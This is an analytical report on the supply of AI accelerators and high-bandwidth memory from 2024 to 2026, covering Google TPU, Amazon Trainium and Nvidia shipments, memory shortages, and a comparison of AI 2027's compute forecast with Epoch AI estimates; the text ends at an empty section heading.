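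Google received 2.2 million TPUs in 2024 and 2.4 million in the first ten months of 2025. The 2025 chips had three times the total computing power of the 2024 chips, 2.2 million H100e compared with 0.73 million, because the v6e replaced the v5e. Google switches production from one TPU to its successor with little overlap, whereas Nvidia usually sells two generations side by side for several quarters.

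The totals in H100e therefore depend on when each switch took place. Epoch AI revised its estimates in January 2026 to assume faster switches and lower Broadcom margins, according to its *Changelog*. This raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%, but the estimated number of chips by only 5%.

### The third quarter of 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100 equivalents.

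Epoch AI estimated Broadcom's TPU revenue for its second fiscal quarter of 2026 at about $5.5 billion. It started with Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in AI revenue, subtracted about 40% for networking products and assumed that TPUs accounted for 85% of the rest.

The same steps roughly reproduce the later figure. Broadcom's AI revenue in its third fiscal quarter was $16.7 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. If networking made up a third of that and TPUs 85% of the rest, TPUs brought in $9.5 billion, or $11,800 for each of 800,000 chips. That is close to the estimated price of a TPUv7. If networking made up 40%, the average would be $10,600.

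At 2.5 H100e, the average chip was slightly stronger than a TPUv7. Rounding could explain the difference, but CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom also began production shipments of the newer TPU 8i in that quarter. According to StorageReview, a full-size cluster of the training version, the TPU 8t, has nearly three times the computing power of a full-size TPUv7 cluster, but that comparison uses the 8t's 4-bit rating. If its 8-bit speed is half as high, each 8t counts as about 3.2 H100e, or 1.4 times as much as a TPUv7.

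The jump is smaller over a full year. Google received about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025, but shipments fell to an estimated 441,000 in the first quarter of 2026 as the much larger TPUv7 replaced the v6e. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the number of chips shipped hardly changed, while their total computing power grew about 2.5x, in line with growth in the computing power added worldwide.

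Forecasts for TPU shipments in 2026 now look too high, unlike most earlier forecasts for Nvidia. UBS expected shipments of 3.7 million, according to MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026), and Rallies' *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units* gives a forecast of about 4.3 million. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.7 million in the first three quarters. Shipments would have to rise to about 2 million in the fourth quarter, 2.5 times the third quarter's level, to reach even the lower forecast. But Broadcom expected its AI revenue to grow by only 30% in its next quarter.

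Some of the gap may arise because the analysts count chips that TSMC has packaged but Broadcom has not yet shipped. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) names MediaTek as a second design partner for the TPUv7, so Broadcom's revenue may not cover every TPU.

### Trainium

Amazon had received 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, equal to roughly 940,000 H100e. About 300,000 arrived in 2024 and 1.1 million in 2025. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley had forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million that year, one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

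Amazon's older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips are much harder to count, with estimates for 2024 ranging from about 200,000 to 1 million. Each has about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power, so even at the high estimate they would make up only about a fifth of the total computing power of Amazon-designed chips.

Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025. Morgan Stanley had expected TSMC to make about 180,000 of them that year, and Amazon has not given a number. For the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI projected about 390,000 Trainium chips of both generations, plus or minus 30%.

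### Who owns the chips

Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to its TPU chips. The table gives a rough breakdown for about the same time. The shares in the second column come from Epoch AI's estimates of each company's purchases. The figures in the third column were calculated by multiplying these shares, and slightly lower ones for earlier years, by Nvidia's shipments outside China through October 2025.

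| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-center revenue, 2025 | Nvidia chips, H100e | Own chips, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9% | 0.9 million | 3.1 million |
| Microsoft | 21% | 2.3 million | Few |
| Meta | 13% | 1.3 million | Few |
| Amazon | 9% | 0.9 million | 0.9 million |
| Oracle | 7% to 8% | 0.7 million | None |

These numbers leave out AMD's chips, which went mostly to Meta and Microsoft, and the discounts large buyers get from Nvidia. Correcting for both would narrow Google's lead over Microsoft but not eliminate it. The five companies bought a little under 60% of Nvidia's output by revenue in 2025 but held 71% of the world's computing power, mainly because Google and Amazon also own nearly all the TPUs and Trainiums.

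Nvidia's sales have started to spread to other buyers. In the quarter ending in January 2026, the same five companies accounted for just over half of its data-center revenue, and other customers led the growth.

### TPUs for Anthropic

In 2025 Google decided to sell TPUs to other companies instead of only renting them out, and SemiAnalysis reports that this sharply increased orders for 2026. In October 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to use up to 1 million TPUs.

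Broadcom was to sell about 400,000 of these chips directly to Anthropic for roughly $10 billion, according to Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*. That is $25,000 per chip, twice what Google pays, although the price may include other parts of the system. At about $10,700 per H100e, the price is still below what Nvidia charges for the B200.

Anthropic pays more per TPU than Google does, which makes shipments harder to estimate from revenue. Ten billion dollars buys 400,000 chips at Anthropic's price but more than 800,000 at Google's. An estimate that applied Google's price to every sale would overcount chips, and the error would grow with Anthropic's share of sales.

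City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic arranged to use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. A TPUv7 draws up to 960 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data center uses about twice as much power as its chips. The agreement would therefore cover about 1.8 million TPUv7s, or 4.2 million H100e, more than all the TPUs Google had received by November 2025.

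Anthropic needs outside financing for chips on this scale. CRN reports that Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone completed the first $35 billion of financing, for one gigawatt of chips, in June 2026. They plan to support more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. The Stack's *Broadcom's revenue booms, but AI labs need help buying custom chips* calls the financing of Broadcom's largest deals murky. The planned expansion is less certain than Google's own orders because lenders could withdraw before the chips are made.

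### Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Microsoft announced its first Maia chip in November 2023. It planned a successor for 2025 but did not introduce the Maia 200 until January 2026. Epoch AI found too little information to estimate how many Maia chips Microsoft uses.

Meta announced its MTIA chip in May 2023. In 2024 it spent roughly a seventh as much with Broadcom as Google did. By March 2026 it had only recently launched its newest model, the MTIA 300, so probably few of the chips it had deployed were of that model.

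OpenAI's chip has kept to its announced schedule so far. OpenAI and Broadcom said in October 2025 that deployment would begin in the second half of 2026, and Broadcom started shipping the chip in its third fiscal quarter, which ended around the beginning of August. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, as saying, without giving quantities, that shipments to both OpenAI and Meta are increasing.

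New accelerators can sell poorly even during a shortage. Intel, which sells its Gaudi accelerators to other companies, missed a modest target of $500 million for 2024. It then forecast 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips for 2025, worth about $3 billion, but wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in mid-2025.

### AMD and Huawei

AMD sells its Instinct accelerators to any customer, as Nvidia does. In October 2023 AMD expected them to bring in $2 billion in 2024, but they brought in more than $5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that AMD shipped about 480,000 that year, equal to 547,000 H100e. In the first three quarters of 2025 it shipped 313,000, equal to 468,000 H100e, so its output grew far more slowly than the world's. US export controls stopped sales of its chip for China and led to an $800 million charge, and customers wanted fewer of its MI325X chips than it had expected. Sales recovered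 in the third quarter, when the more powerful MI350 series arrived.

Huawei's output of Ascend chips rose from about 450,000 in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025. Their total computing power rose faster, from 180,000 to 530,000 H100e, because most of the 2025 chips were the newer 910C. Bloomberg had reported a figure of about 300,000 910Cs for 2025 and a plan to double it in 2026. Epoch AI estimates 600,000 910Cs for 2025, which would mean Huawei reached the planned 2026 level a year early, but the outside estimates Epoch AI relied on disagree widely. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing power of the largest AI data center in the United States. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, sold about 110,000 accelerators in 2025 and aimed for 500,000 in 2026, but each has only about 0.26 H100e of computing power.

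### Whether custom chips added to the world's supply

Custom chips need the same packaging and memory as Nvidia's, so an extra TPU may take the place of an Nvidia chip. This probably happened in the winter of 2024 to 2025, when there was almost no spare CoWoS packaging capacity.

Custom chips probably added to the total from the spring of 2025. TPUs and Trainiums use CoWoS-S packaging, which was no longer scarce by mid-2025, so Google could increase its orders without taking CoWoS-L packaging from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Google received TPUs equivalent to 1.4 million H100s in the second and third quarters of that year.

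Memory became the tighter limit in late 2025, and the number of H100e that a fixed supply of memory yields depends on the chip model. A TPU v6e has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, or about 34 gigabytes per H100e, compared with about 76 for the B200, 82 for the TPUv7 and 114 for the B300. The same supply of memory therefore yields more than twice as many H100e in v6e chips as in B200s, although chips with less memory are less useful for running large models. Replacing a B200 with a TPUv7 changes the world's total very little.

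Nvidia's share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply by value rose from 46% to 69% in 2025, while the combined share of Google, Amazon and AMD stayed at about 20% as the market doubled. Nvidia gained share from other buyers, including Chinese companies that lost access to HBM when US restrictions took effect in December 2024.

Packaging capacity was short again by July 2026, so custom chips were again competing with Nvidia's for it. One analyst cited by Epoch AI claims that a shortage of TPUs has forced Google to buy large numbers of Nvidia GPUs. If so, another TPU for Google would free an Nvidia chip for another buyer, but Google and Nvidia could not both expand using the same packaging line. Adding separate forecasts for TPUs and Nvidia chips can therefore count the same capacity twice.

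## 2025 and 2026: Blackwell, Rubin and the memory shortage

Despite growing competition from custom chips, Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, more than double the $51.2 billion it reported for the same quarter of 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025).

Before that, growth in Nvidia's data-center revenue had slowed from more than 100% in fiscal 2025 to 66% year over year in the quarter to October 2025. A forecast that extended that slowdown would have missed the 110% increase that followed. Buyers other than hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, contributed most to the faster growth. Data-center sales to these buyers nearly tripled from a year earlier to $47.5 billion, while hyperscalers spent 71% more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

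### From Blackwell to Rubin

Nvidia shipped the first Blackwell chips in late 2024. In the quarter to January 2025, they brought in $11 billion, about a third of the company's data-center revenue. Epoch AI notes that sales of the older H100 and H200 rose again in the summer of 2025, just after Nvidia had described the transition to Blackwell as nearly complete.

The date of such a transition affects computing power more than revenue. At Epoch AI's prices, $11 billion buys about 740,000 H100e in Blackwell racks but only about 430,000 in H100s and H200s. A forecaster who predicted Nvidia's revenue correctly but expected Blackwell a quarter too early would have overestimated the computing power added that quarter.

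Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, began shipping in August 2026 in Vera Rubin systems, which pair the GPU with a new general-purpose processor. That month Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, forecast that Rubin would provide about 20% of the quarter's data-center revenue, as reported in 凤凰网's *英伟达CFO：存储采购成本大涨 供应是限制产能主要瓶颈* (2026). Rubin provided nearly $20 billion, or just under 19%.

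The forecast was almost exact in dollars. Nvidia had expected total revenue of $108 billion, including about $100 billion from data centers, so the forecast share of 20% was about $20 billion. Total revenue was nearly $8 billion higher than expected, and most of the surplus must have come from Blackwell. Nvidia says Rubin had the fastest start of any of its products. Rubin brought in almost twice as much in its first quarter as Blackwell's $11 billion, but Nvidia had grown much larger by then, and Blackwell had made up a larger share of sales in its own first quarter.

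### Sales lost to export controls

China bought about 19% of Nvidia's data-center products until October 2023, when the United States banned the chips Nvidia had adapted for that market. Their replacement, the H20, brought in about 13% of Nvidia's computing revenue from February 2024 until the US government restricted it in April 2025. H20 sales then fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October, according to a summary of the *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*.

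Nvidia's other customers more than made up for the lost H20 sales. Data-center revenue grew by about $10 billion in the quarter to October 2025, twice what the H20 had earned in its last full quarter. Nvidia assumes no data-center computing revenue from China in its forecasts for 2026, so any sales there would add to the forecast totals.

The effect on the world's computing power was smaller still. At about $11,400 each, $4.6 billion of H20s comes to 400,000 chips, which provide only about 60,000 H100e of computing power. Blackwell chips sold in the same quarter provided roughly 1.7 million H100e. The H20 accounted for 13% of Nvidia's computing revenue but only about 3% of the computing power it delivered. Ignoring export controls would therefore have caused a noticeable error in a forecast in dollars but hardly any in a forecast in H100e.

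### Forecasts for the next quarter and the next year

By 2025 analysts and Nvidia were forecasting the company's next results much more accurately than in May 2023, when Nvidia's guidance exceeded the average analyst forecast by 54%. The table compares total revenue with the forecasts made before each set of results. The average analyst forecasts come from South's *Complete NVIDIA (NVDA) Q3 Earnings Coverage* (2025), Asianet Newsable's *MU, SNDK, SKHY* and Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、8〜10月期は売上高倍増 フアン氏辞任後の初決算* (2026).

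| Quarter ending | Forecaster | Forecast | Revenue | Revenue above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Analysts | $55.1 billion | $57.0 billion | 3% |
| January 2026 | Nvidia | $65.0 billion | $68.1 billion | 5% |
| April 2026 | Nvidia | $78.0 billion | $81.6 billion | 5% |
| July 2026 | Analysts | $92.1 billion | $96.2 billion | 4% |
| October 2026 | Nvidia | $108.0 billion | $115.8 billion | 7% |
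| October 2026 | Analysts | $109.1 billion | $115.8 billion | 6% |

Every forecast was too low, so the errors add up over several quarters. Nvidia has an incentive to promise a little less than it expects to deliver, and analysts base their forecasts on what it promises.

Analysts have been further off about fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. In August 2026 they expected Nvidia's revenue to grow by 45% that year, while Kress forecast about 70%, which she raised to 75% in November. If Nvidia earns the $130 billion it expects in the current quarter, its revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $424 billion, and the difference between 45% and 75% growth will be $127 billion.

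The forecast of $130 billion is 12% above the previous quarter's revenue, but the quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. Revenue per week would rise by only about 4%, after rising by 18% and 20% in the previous two quarters.

In August, Nvidia told investors that its customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling of demand in the following year, but that suppliers could support growth of about 70%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026). The doubling is best read as an upper limit, because rival cloud companies may be planning for the same users, as TSMC's C.C. Wei has complained. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that memory was limiting the company's growth.

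### Why HBM uses so many wafers

Ordinary computer memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. High-bandwidth memory is also DRAM, but it takes more work to make. The manufacturer etches thousands of narrow holes through each die and fills them with copper, then grinds the wafer until it is thinner than a human hair. It bonds eight or twelve dies into a stack on a base die, which exchanges data with the processor.

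The copper connections and the circuits that serve them take up space that an ordinary DRAM die would use for storage, so each wafer holds fewer bits. Stacking wastes more, because one faulty layer can ruin all the others. If each layer has a 99% chance of surviving the process, 89% of twelve-layer stacks will work, but at 97% per layer only 69% will. Briefly's *Chip wafer shortage will run through 2030 as AI demand overwhelms supply* quotes Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, as saying in March 2026 that "once you make the HBM, we have to use a lot of wafers."

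At first, memory makers could expand HBM output more easily than TSMC could expand its packaging lines, because they already ran large DRAM factories for computers and phones and could switch part of that production to HBM. They also had a financial incentive to switch. In October 2025, HBM made up between 20% and 30% of the DRAM that SK Hynix shipped but more than half of its operating profit, according to the Korean newspaper 아시아경제's *'슈퍼사이클' SK하이닉스 "HBM, 2027년까지 공급 부족"* (2025).

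Manufacturers cannot keep switching production to HBM for long at the rate AI companies would like. Suppose HBM starts at a fifth of a manufacturer's DRAM output, measured in bits, and doubles every year while total output grows by 25% a year. After three years, HBM makes up 82% of the total, and output of all other memory has fallen by more than half. In the fourth year, doubling HBM again would take more than the manufacturer's entire output. In practice the limit comes sooner, because each bit of HBM uses more wafer area than the bit it replaces.

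The switch is already raising prices for computer and phone buyers. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026) cites a Gartner forecast that combined prices for DRAM and solid-state drives would rise 130% by the end of 2026, and that PC shipments would fall 10.4% that year.

### More memory in every chip

Demand for memory has also grown faster than the number of accelerators. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, a B200 has about 190, and its successor, the B300, has about 290. If Nvidia sold the same number of chips but replaced every H100 with a B300, it would need 3.6 times as much memory.

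Part of this increase kept pace with the processors, but the B300 also needs about 50% more memory per H100e than the B200. By the quarter to October 2025, the B300 made up two thirds of Blackwell revenue, so the change reached most of Nvidia's production within months. Forecasters who converted HBM supply into chips at the B200's rate would have predicted too many chips.

To estimate how this affected costs, Epoch AI multiplied the cost of each chip's components by the number of chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon produced each quarter.

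| Component | Share of spending, first quarter of 2024 | Share of spending, fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts | 15% | 9% to 10% |

Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase, which implies that spending on it rose from about $12 billion to $32 billion. Packaging's share of spending fell, even though the companies spent more on it.

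If every cost estimate is wrong in the least favorable direction, memory's 52% share could be anywhere from 42% to 62%, and its 63% share anywhere from 54% to 73%. The ranges overlap, but both figures rely on the same kinds of price estimates, so an error would probably shift them in the same direction and leave most of the rise intact.

These amounts make at least one market forecast look far too low. Counterpoint Research projected an HBM market of roughly $43 billion by 2027, according to *SK Hynix sells out DRAM, NAND, and HBM capacity into 2026* (Jacobs, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers had already spent about three quarters of that in 2025.

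### How long suppliers expect the shortage to last

SK Hynix, which has 57% of the HBM market, sells most of its output long before making it. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 the company had sold all its HBM for that year and almost all for 2025. By October 2025 it had sold its 2026 production of HBM, ordinary DRAM and flash memory. SK Hynix said that OpenAI's planned Stargate data centers alone would need more than twice the HBM capacity the whole industry then had.

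The company has pushed back its estimate of when supply will catch up each time demand exceeded its plans. In October 2025 it expected HBM supply to remain tight through 2027. Five months later Chey said the shortage would last until about 2030, with the industry's supply of memory wafers more than 20% below demand. In July 2026 SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history and that demand would exceed his company's capacity even after 2030, according to Yang and Li's Reuters report, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*.

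In October 2026, SK hynix again predicted that the memory shortage would last until 2030. 조 (2026), in *[컨콜] SK하이닉스 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지 지속 전망"* reports that the company expects the amount of DRAM the industry can sell to grow by a mid-20s percentage in 2027, about the same as in 2026. To grow by 75% as it forecasts, Nvidia would therefore have to take a larger share of the supply, charge more per chip, or both.

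SK Hynix benefits when customers believe that memory will stay scarce, because they sign longer contracts at higher prices. The bank UBS forecasts a shorter shortage, with DRAM undersupplied until at least the second quarter of 2028, according to TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices* (2026). But SK Hynix's results leave little doubt that memory is scarce now. Its quarterly operating profit rose from $8 billion in the autumn of 2025 to $62.1 billion a year later, according to Inc. Russia's *Новости* (2026). With the industry's output growing by only about a quarter, most of that increase must have come from higher prices.

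New plants can't relieve the shortage quickly. A memory factory needs a building with clean rooms, then hundreds of specialized machines, and months of adjustment before its yield is high enough. SK Hynix spent two years building its M15X plant in Cheongju. It opened the plant early, in October 2025, but was only then moving in the first machines and did not expect the plant to add to HBM production until 2026. Chey says securing additional wafers takes four to five years. Samsung's next large plant and Micron's HBM plant in Hiroshima are both due in 2028.

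### Nvidia's purchase commitments

Nvidia has responded by promising to buy far more, and further in advance. Its supply commitments, which are contracts to buy components or pay for manufacturing capacity in future years, rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Nvidia attributes both increases mainly to memory.

According to Tom's Hardware, $69 billion of the $390 billion falls due by the end of January 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and $26 billion later. The fiscal 2028 commitments are roughly enough to supply all the growth Nvidia forecasts for that year. Growth of 75% would bring revenue to about $741 billion, and at the gross margin of 72% to 73% that Nvidia expects, the products it sells would cost it $200 billion to $208 billion. So close a match is partly luck, since parts bought late in the year go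 into the next year's products and some costs fall outside the commitments.

Some of this money will enlarge supply. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that the Taiwanese company Kinsus would expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia's package substrates to more than 3.5 times its present level. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and investments of billions at another, SPIL. Kress has said that Nvidia could also pay suppliers in advance or help finance their expansion. A supplier with a guaranteed buyer takes less risk in building a plant and can borrow more cheaply.

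But about 70% of the commitments fall due by January 2028, before most of the new memory plants open. Even the Kinsus expansion will not be complete until the third quarter of 2028. For the next year, then, the contracts mostly give Nvidia a larger share of the output of existing and nearly finished plants. That helps Nvidia meet its forecast, but some of its additional memory would otherwise have gone to phone makers and companies that design competing accelerators. Only part of the $390 billion therefore adds to the world's supply.

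The commitments have not protected Nvidia from rising memory prices. Kress spoke in August of "extreme pricing conditions" and said the increases had exceeded the company's expectations, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Says Memory Pricing Beyond 'Expectations'* (2026). Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from about 75% to 71% or 72%, and to recover slightly in fiscal 2028 as it charges customers more. Part of the 75% revenue growth will therefore come from higher prices. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing revenue by an assumed price, so it will overcount them unless it raises that price to match.

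### The risk of a glut

Long contracts and new plants could leave the industry with too much memory if demand for AI weakens. The risk is especially high for memory because manufacturers commit to plants years before they sell the output. TechCentral reports that the South Korean government's plan to double the country's memory capacity within five years worried some investors for this reason. In late October 2026, SK Hynix's shares were nearly 50% below their mid-year peak, as investors feared that construction delays and doubts about profits would slow spending on AI.

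Nvidia has taken over part of this risk from its suppliers. If its revenue grew by 45% in fiscal 2028 instead of 75%, it would spend about $169 billion on the products it sold, $34 billion less than it has committed to spend. It has also guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including $105 billion for a data-center campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. A fall in AI spending could leave Nvidia with components it doesn't need while also requiring it to pay its customers' unpaid bills.

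However, the planned expansion is modest compared with the recent growth in demand. Doubling capacity in five years requires growth of only 15% a year. SK Hynix plans to invest at least $30 billion in 2026, about 30% more than in 2025 but less than half of what it earned in one quarter. Long-term agreements already cover over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. This makes a glut less likely in those years than around 2030, when more of the new plants will be running and many current contracts will have ended.

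Even an early glut might not reduce the number of accelerators shipped much at first. Nvidia would already have committed to paying for the memory, and it would probably cut its prices rather than store the parts, since it could cut them considerably and still profit on each chip. Its commitments are therefore better evidence of how many chips it will ship in 2027 than of how much it will earn from them.

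## Forecasts of 2024 and 2025 against the stock since

Forecasts of the world's stock of accelerators are rarer than forecasts of Nvidia's sales. The most explicit is Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast*, written for AI 2027 in April 2025. He put the stock at 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 and expected it to reach 100 million by the end of 2027. So far, the stock has grown faster than he forecast, although his starting estimate, for 2024, was too high.

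### How Dean arrived at 100 million

Dean expected the computing power of each square millimeter of processor die to grow 1.35x a year, and the total die area in new accelerators to grow 1.65x a year. He multiplied the two rates to get 2.23x a year, which he rounded to 2.25x.

The 1.35x is a historical trend that Dean checked against Nvidia's plans. He rated the H100 at 1 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, the B200 at 2.5 quadrillion and the coming Rubin chip at 6 quadrillion. Rubin would be six times as fast as the H100 but have 2.4 times the die area, so each square millimeter would do 2.5 times as much work. That is a growth rate of 1.36x a year over three years.

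Dean arrived at the 1.65x by asking which component would run short. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced families of production lines in 2023, and he calculated that they would need no more than about 40% by 2027 even if production doubled every year. That left packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the possible constraints. He forecast that both would grow 1.65x a year, which he reached by starting from an annual doubling and reducing it to allow for harder manufacturing.

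Only the figures for 2027 depend much on AI 2027's scenario of rapid AI progress. Dean assumed that by then AI companies would automate part of chip design and produce a wave of chips specialized for inference. This assumption raised his efficiency estimate for that year from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's.

### The forecast and the record

Epoch AI reported a stock of more than 15 million H100e on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The estimates for Nvidia stopped on October 26, 2025, when its last reported quarter ended, so the total leaves out more than two months of its 2025 sales. The total is lower than Dean's forecast of 18 million for the end of 2025, but because of this gap it doesn't show that the forecast was too high.

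Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, published in May 2026, puts the stock at roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. The stock had tripled during the year, and additions were 2.7 times those of 2024.

The table compares these figures with Dean's, in millions of H100e. The estimates for 2023 and 2024 are sums of the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in late January 2026. The range for 2026 is a projection explained at the end of this section.

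| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions, AI 2027 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Additions, from Epoch AI's data | 1.3 | 5.3 | 13 to 14 | 25 to 32 | |
| Stock at year's end, AI 2027 | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Stock at year's end, from Epoch AI's data | 1.6 | 6.9 | About 20 | 45 to 52 | |

Dean's numbers for 2023 and 2024 were estimates of the past, so 2025 is the first year that tests his forecast. His forecast of additions was about 20% too low, and his forecast of the stock was about 10% too low. The error in the stock forecast is smaller than the uncertainty in the record, since Epoch AI's 90% intervals for Nvidia's main chips extend about 15% in either direction.

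Dean's forecast of the stock was close because two larger errors partly canceled. His starting point of 8.5 million was 23% above Epoch AI's figure of 6.9 million. He expected the stock to grow 2.1x in 2025, but it grew about 2.9x. Had he started from Epoch AI's figure and expected the same growth, he would have forecast 14.6 million, 27% below the actual stock.

Dean's estimate of 10 million H100e for March 2025, the month before he published, was much more accurate. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to 9.6 million at the end of that month. Nvidia and its competitors had added 2.7 million H100e in the first three months of the year, almost enough to make up for his overestimate of the 2024 stock.

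Dean's 18 million is fairly compared with the 20 million H100e delivered, because Dean's stock is essentially a running total of production. It would be too high as a count of the chips running at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at about 16 million H100e if installation takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late that year it had cut this to weeks.

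### Chip efficiency was right and production was too low

Nvidia's shipments can be used to test Dean's two growth rates separately. Nvidia shipped an average of 0.82 H100e of computing power per processor die in 2024 and 1.12 in the first three quarters of 2025, counting two dies in each Blackwell chip and one in each of the others. This growth of 1.36x almost matches Dean's 1.35x, although his levels for all accelerators (0.90 and 1.22) were somewhat higher. He also expected Rubin to enter mass production in late 2026, and Nvidia began shipping it in August of that year.

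The forecast underestimated growth in production. If chips from other designers improved at a similar rate, growth of 2.7x in additions means that total die area grew about 2.0x in 2025, rather than the forecast 1.65x. That is close to the estimated 2.1x growth in the number of wafers TSMC could package.

Dean would have been right if he had kept his first estimate. A doubling of production multiplied by 1.35 gives growth of 2.7x, which is what Epoch AI later found. Applied to his estimate of 5 million H100e for 2024, that growth would have given 13.5 million for 2025.

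AI 2027's forecasts of electricity and spending were further off. Dean expected the world's AI data centers to need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The chips in Epoch AI's January 2026 count would draw over 10 gigawatts at full power, and a data center uses about twice as much as its chips, so the data centers probably needed more than 20 gigawatts. For 2026 he forecast $600 billion of spending on AI data centers, while Epoch AI expects total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion. The two spending figures may not cover quite the same things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that computing power has cost more than he expected.

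### Why the starting estimate was too high

Dean's figure of 8.5 million H100e for the end of 2024 was too high because he overestimated the stock from earlier years. He put the stock at the end of 2023 at 4 million, but Epoch AI's records contain only 1.6 million. His estimate of 5 million produced in 2024 was slightly below Epoch AI's 5.3 million.

Nvidia's shipments account for little of that gap. Dean estimated that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e in 2023, and Epoch AI's figures add up to 1.1 million. He assumed that Nvidia had 60% of the market, which leaves 0.8 million for everyone else, mostly Google. Epoch AI later estimated that Google received only about 0.2 million H100e of TPUs that year. Most of the rest of the gap comes from chips from before 2023. Dean's numbers imply 2 million H100e of them, while Epoch AI lists 0.3 million.

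Epoch AI's records omit older sales, which account for some of the missing chips. The records cover Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. If those companies had the same share of additions in 2023 as in 2024, additions that year rise from 1.3 million to 1.7 million. If Nvidia's sales before 2022 grew 2.3x a year, its chips from that period total about 0.2 million. With both corrections, the stock at the end of 2023 is about 2.2 million, not counting Google's oldest TPUs, which is still little more than half of Dean's estimate.

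Dean had little data to work from. AI 2027 cites Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which estimated that Meta and Microsoft each owned 150,000 to 600,000 H100e at the start of 2024, and Google and Amazon 400,000 to 1.4 million each. Together, the four companies could have owned between 1.1 million and 4 million. Dean chose values near the middle of each range, but Epoch AI's later count for the whole world suggests that the actual figures were nearer the low end.

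The mistake matters less each year, since even an error of 2 million H100e in the 2023 stock is only about 10% of the stock at the end of 2025, but it has a larger effect on historical growth rates. Growth from Dean's 4 million to Epoch AI's 20 million is 2.2x a year for 2024 and 2025, whereas Epoch AI's own figures give 3.6x.

### Forecasts for individual companies

Dean also forecast how the stock would be divided among owners. The table shows his estimate of each owner's computing power at the end of 2024 plus the gain he expected in 2025. The right-hand column gives Epoch AI's estimates.

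| Company | AI 2027, end of 2025 | Epoch AI, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.0 million H100e | About 5 million |
| Meta | 2.7 million | 2.3 million |
| xAI | 1.5 million | 0.6 to 0.7 million |

The forecast for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was more than twice the actual figure. Dean based it on the company's announcement that it would spend around $30 billion on AI servers that year. His forecasts for the other companies, which he made by estimating what share of their announced capital budgets would go to servers, were more accurate.

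Dean's estimate for OpenAI was accurate. He expected it to use an average of 1 million H100e in 2025, up from 250,000 in 2024. OpenAI has since disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it rents, and Epoch AI used this to estimate that it had about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Averaging the start and end of each year gives 250,000 for 2024 and 1.05 million for 2025. The share of the stock used by the leading developer matters as much as the total in AI 2027, because Dean expected that share to grow 1.5x a year on top of the stock's own growth.

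### The effect of the two H100e definitions

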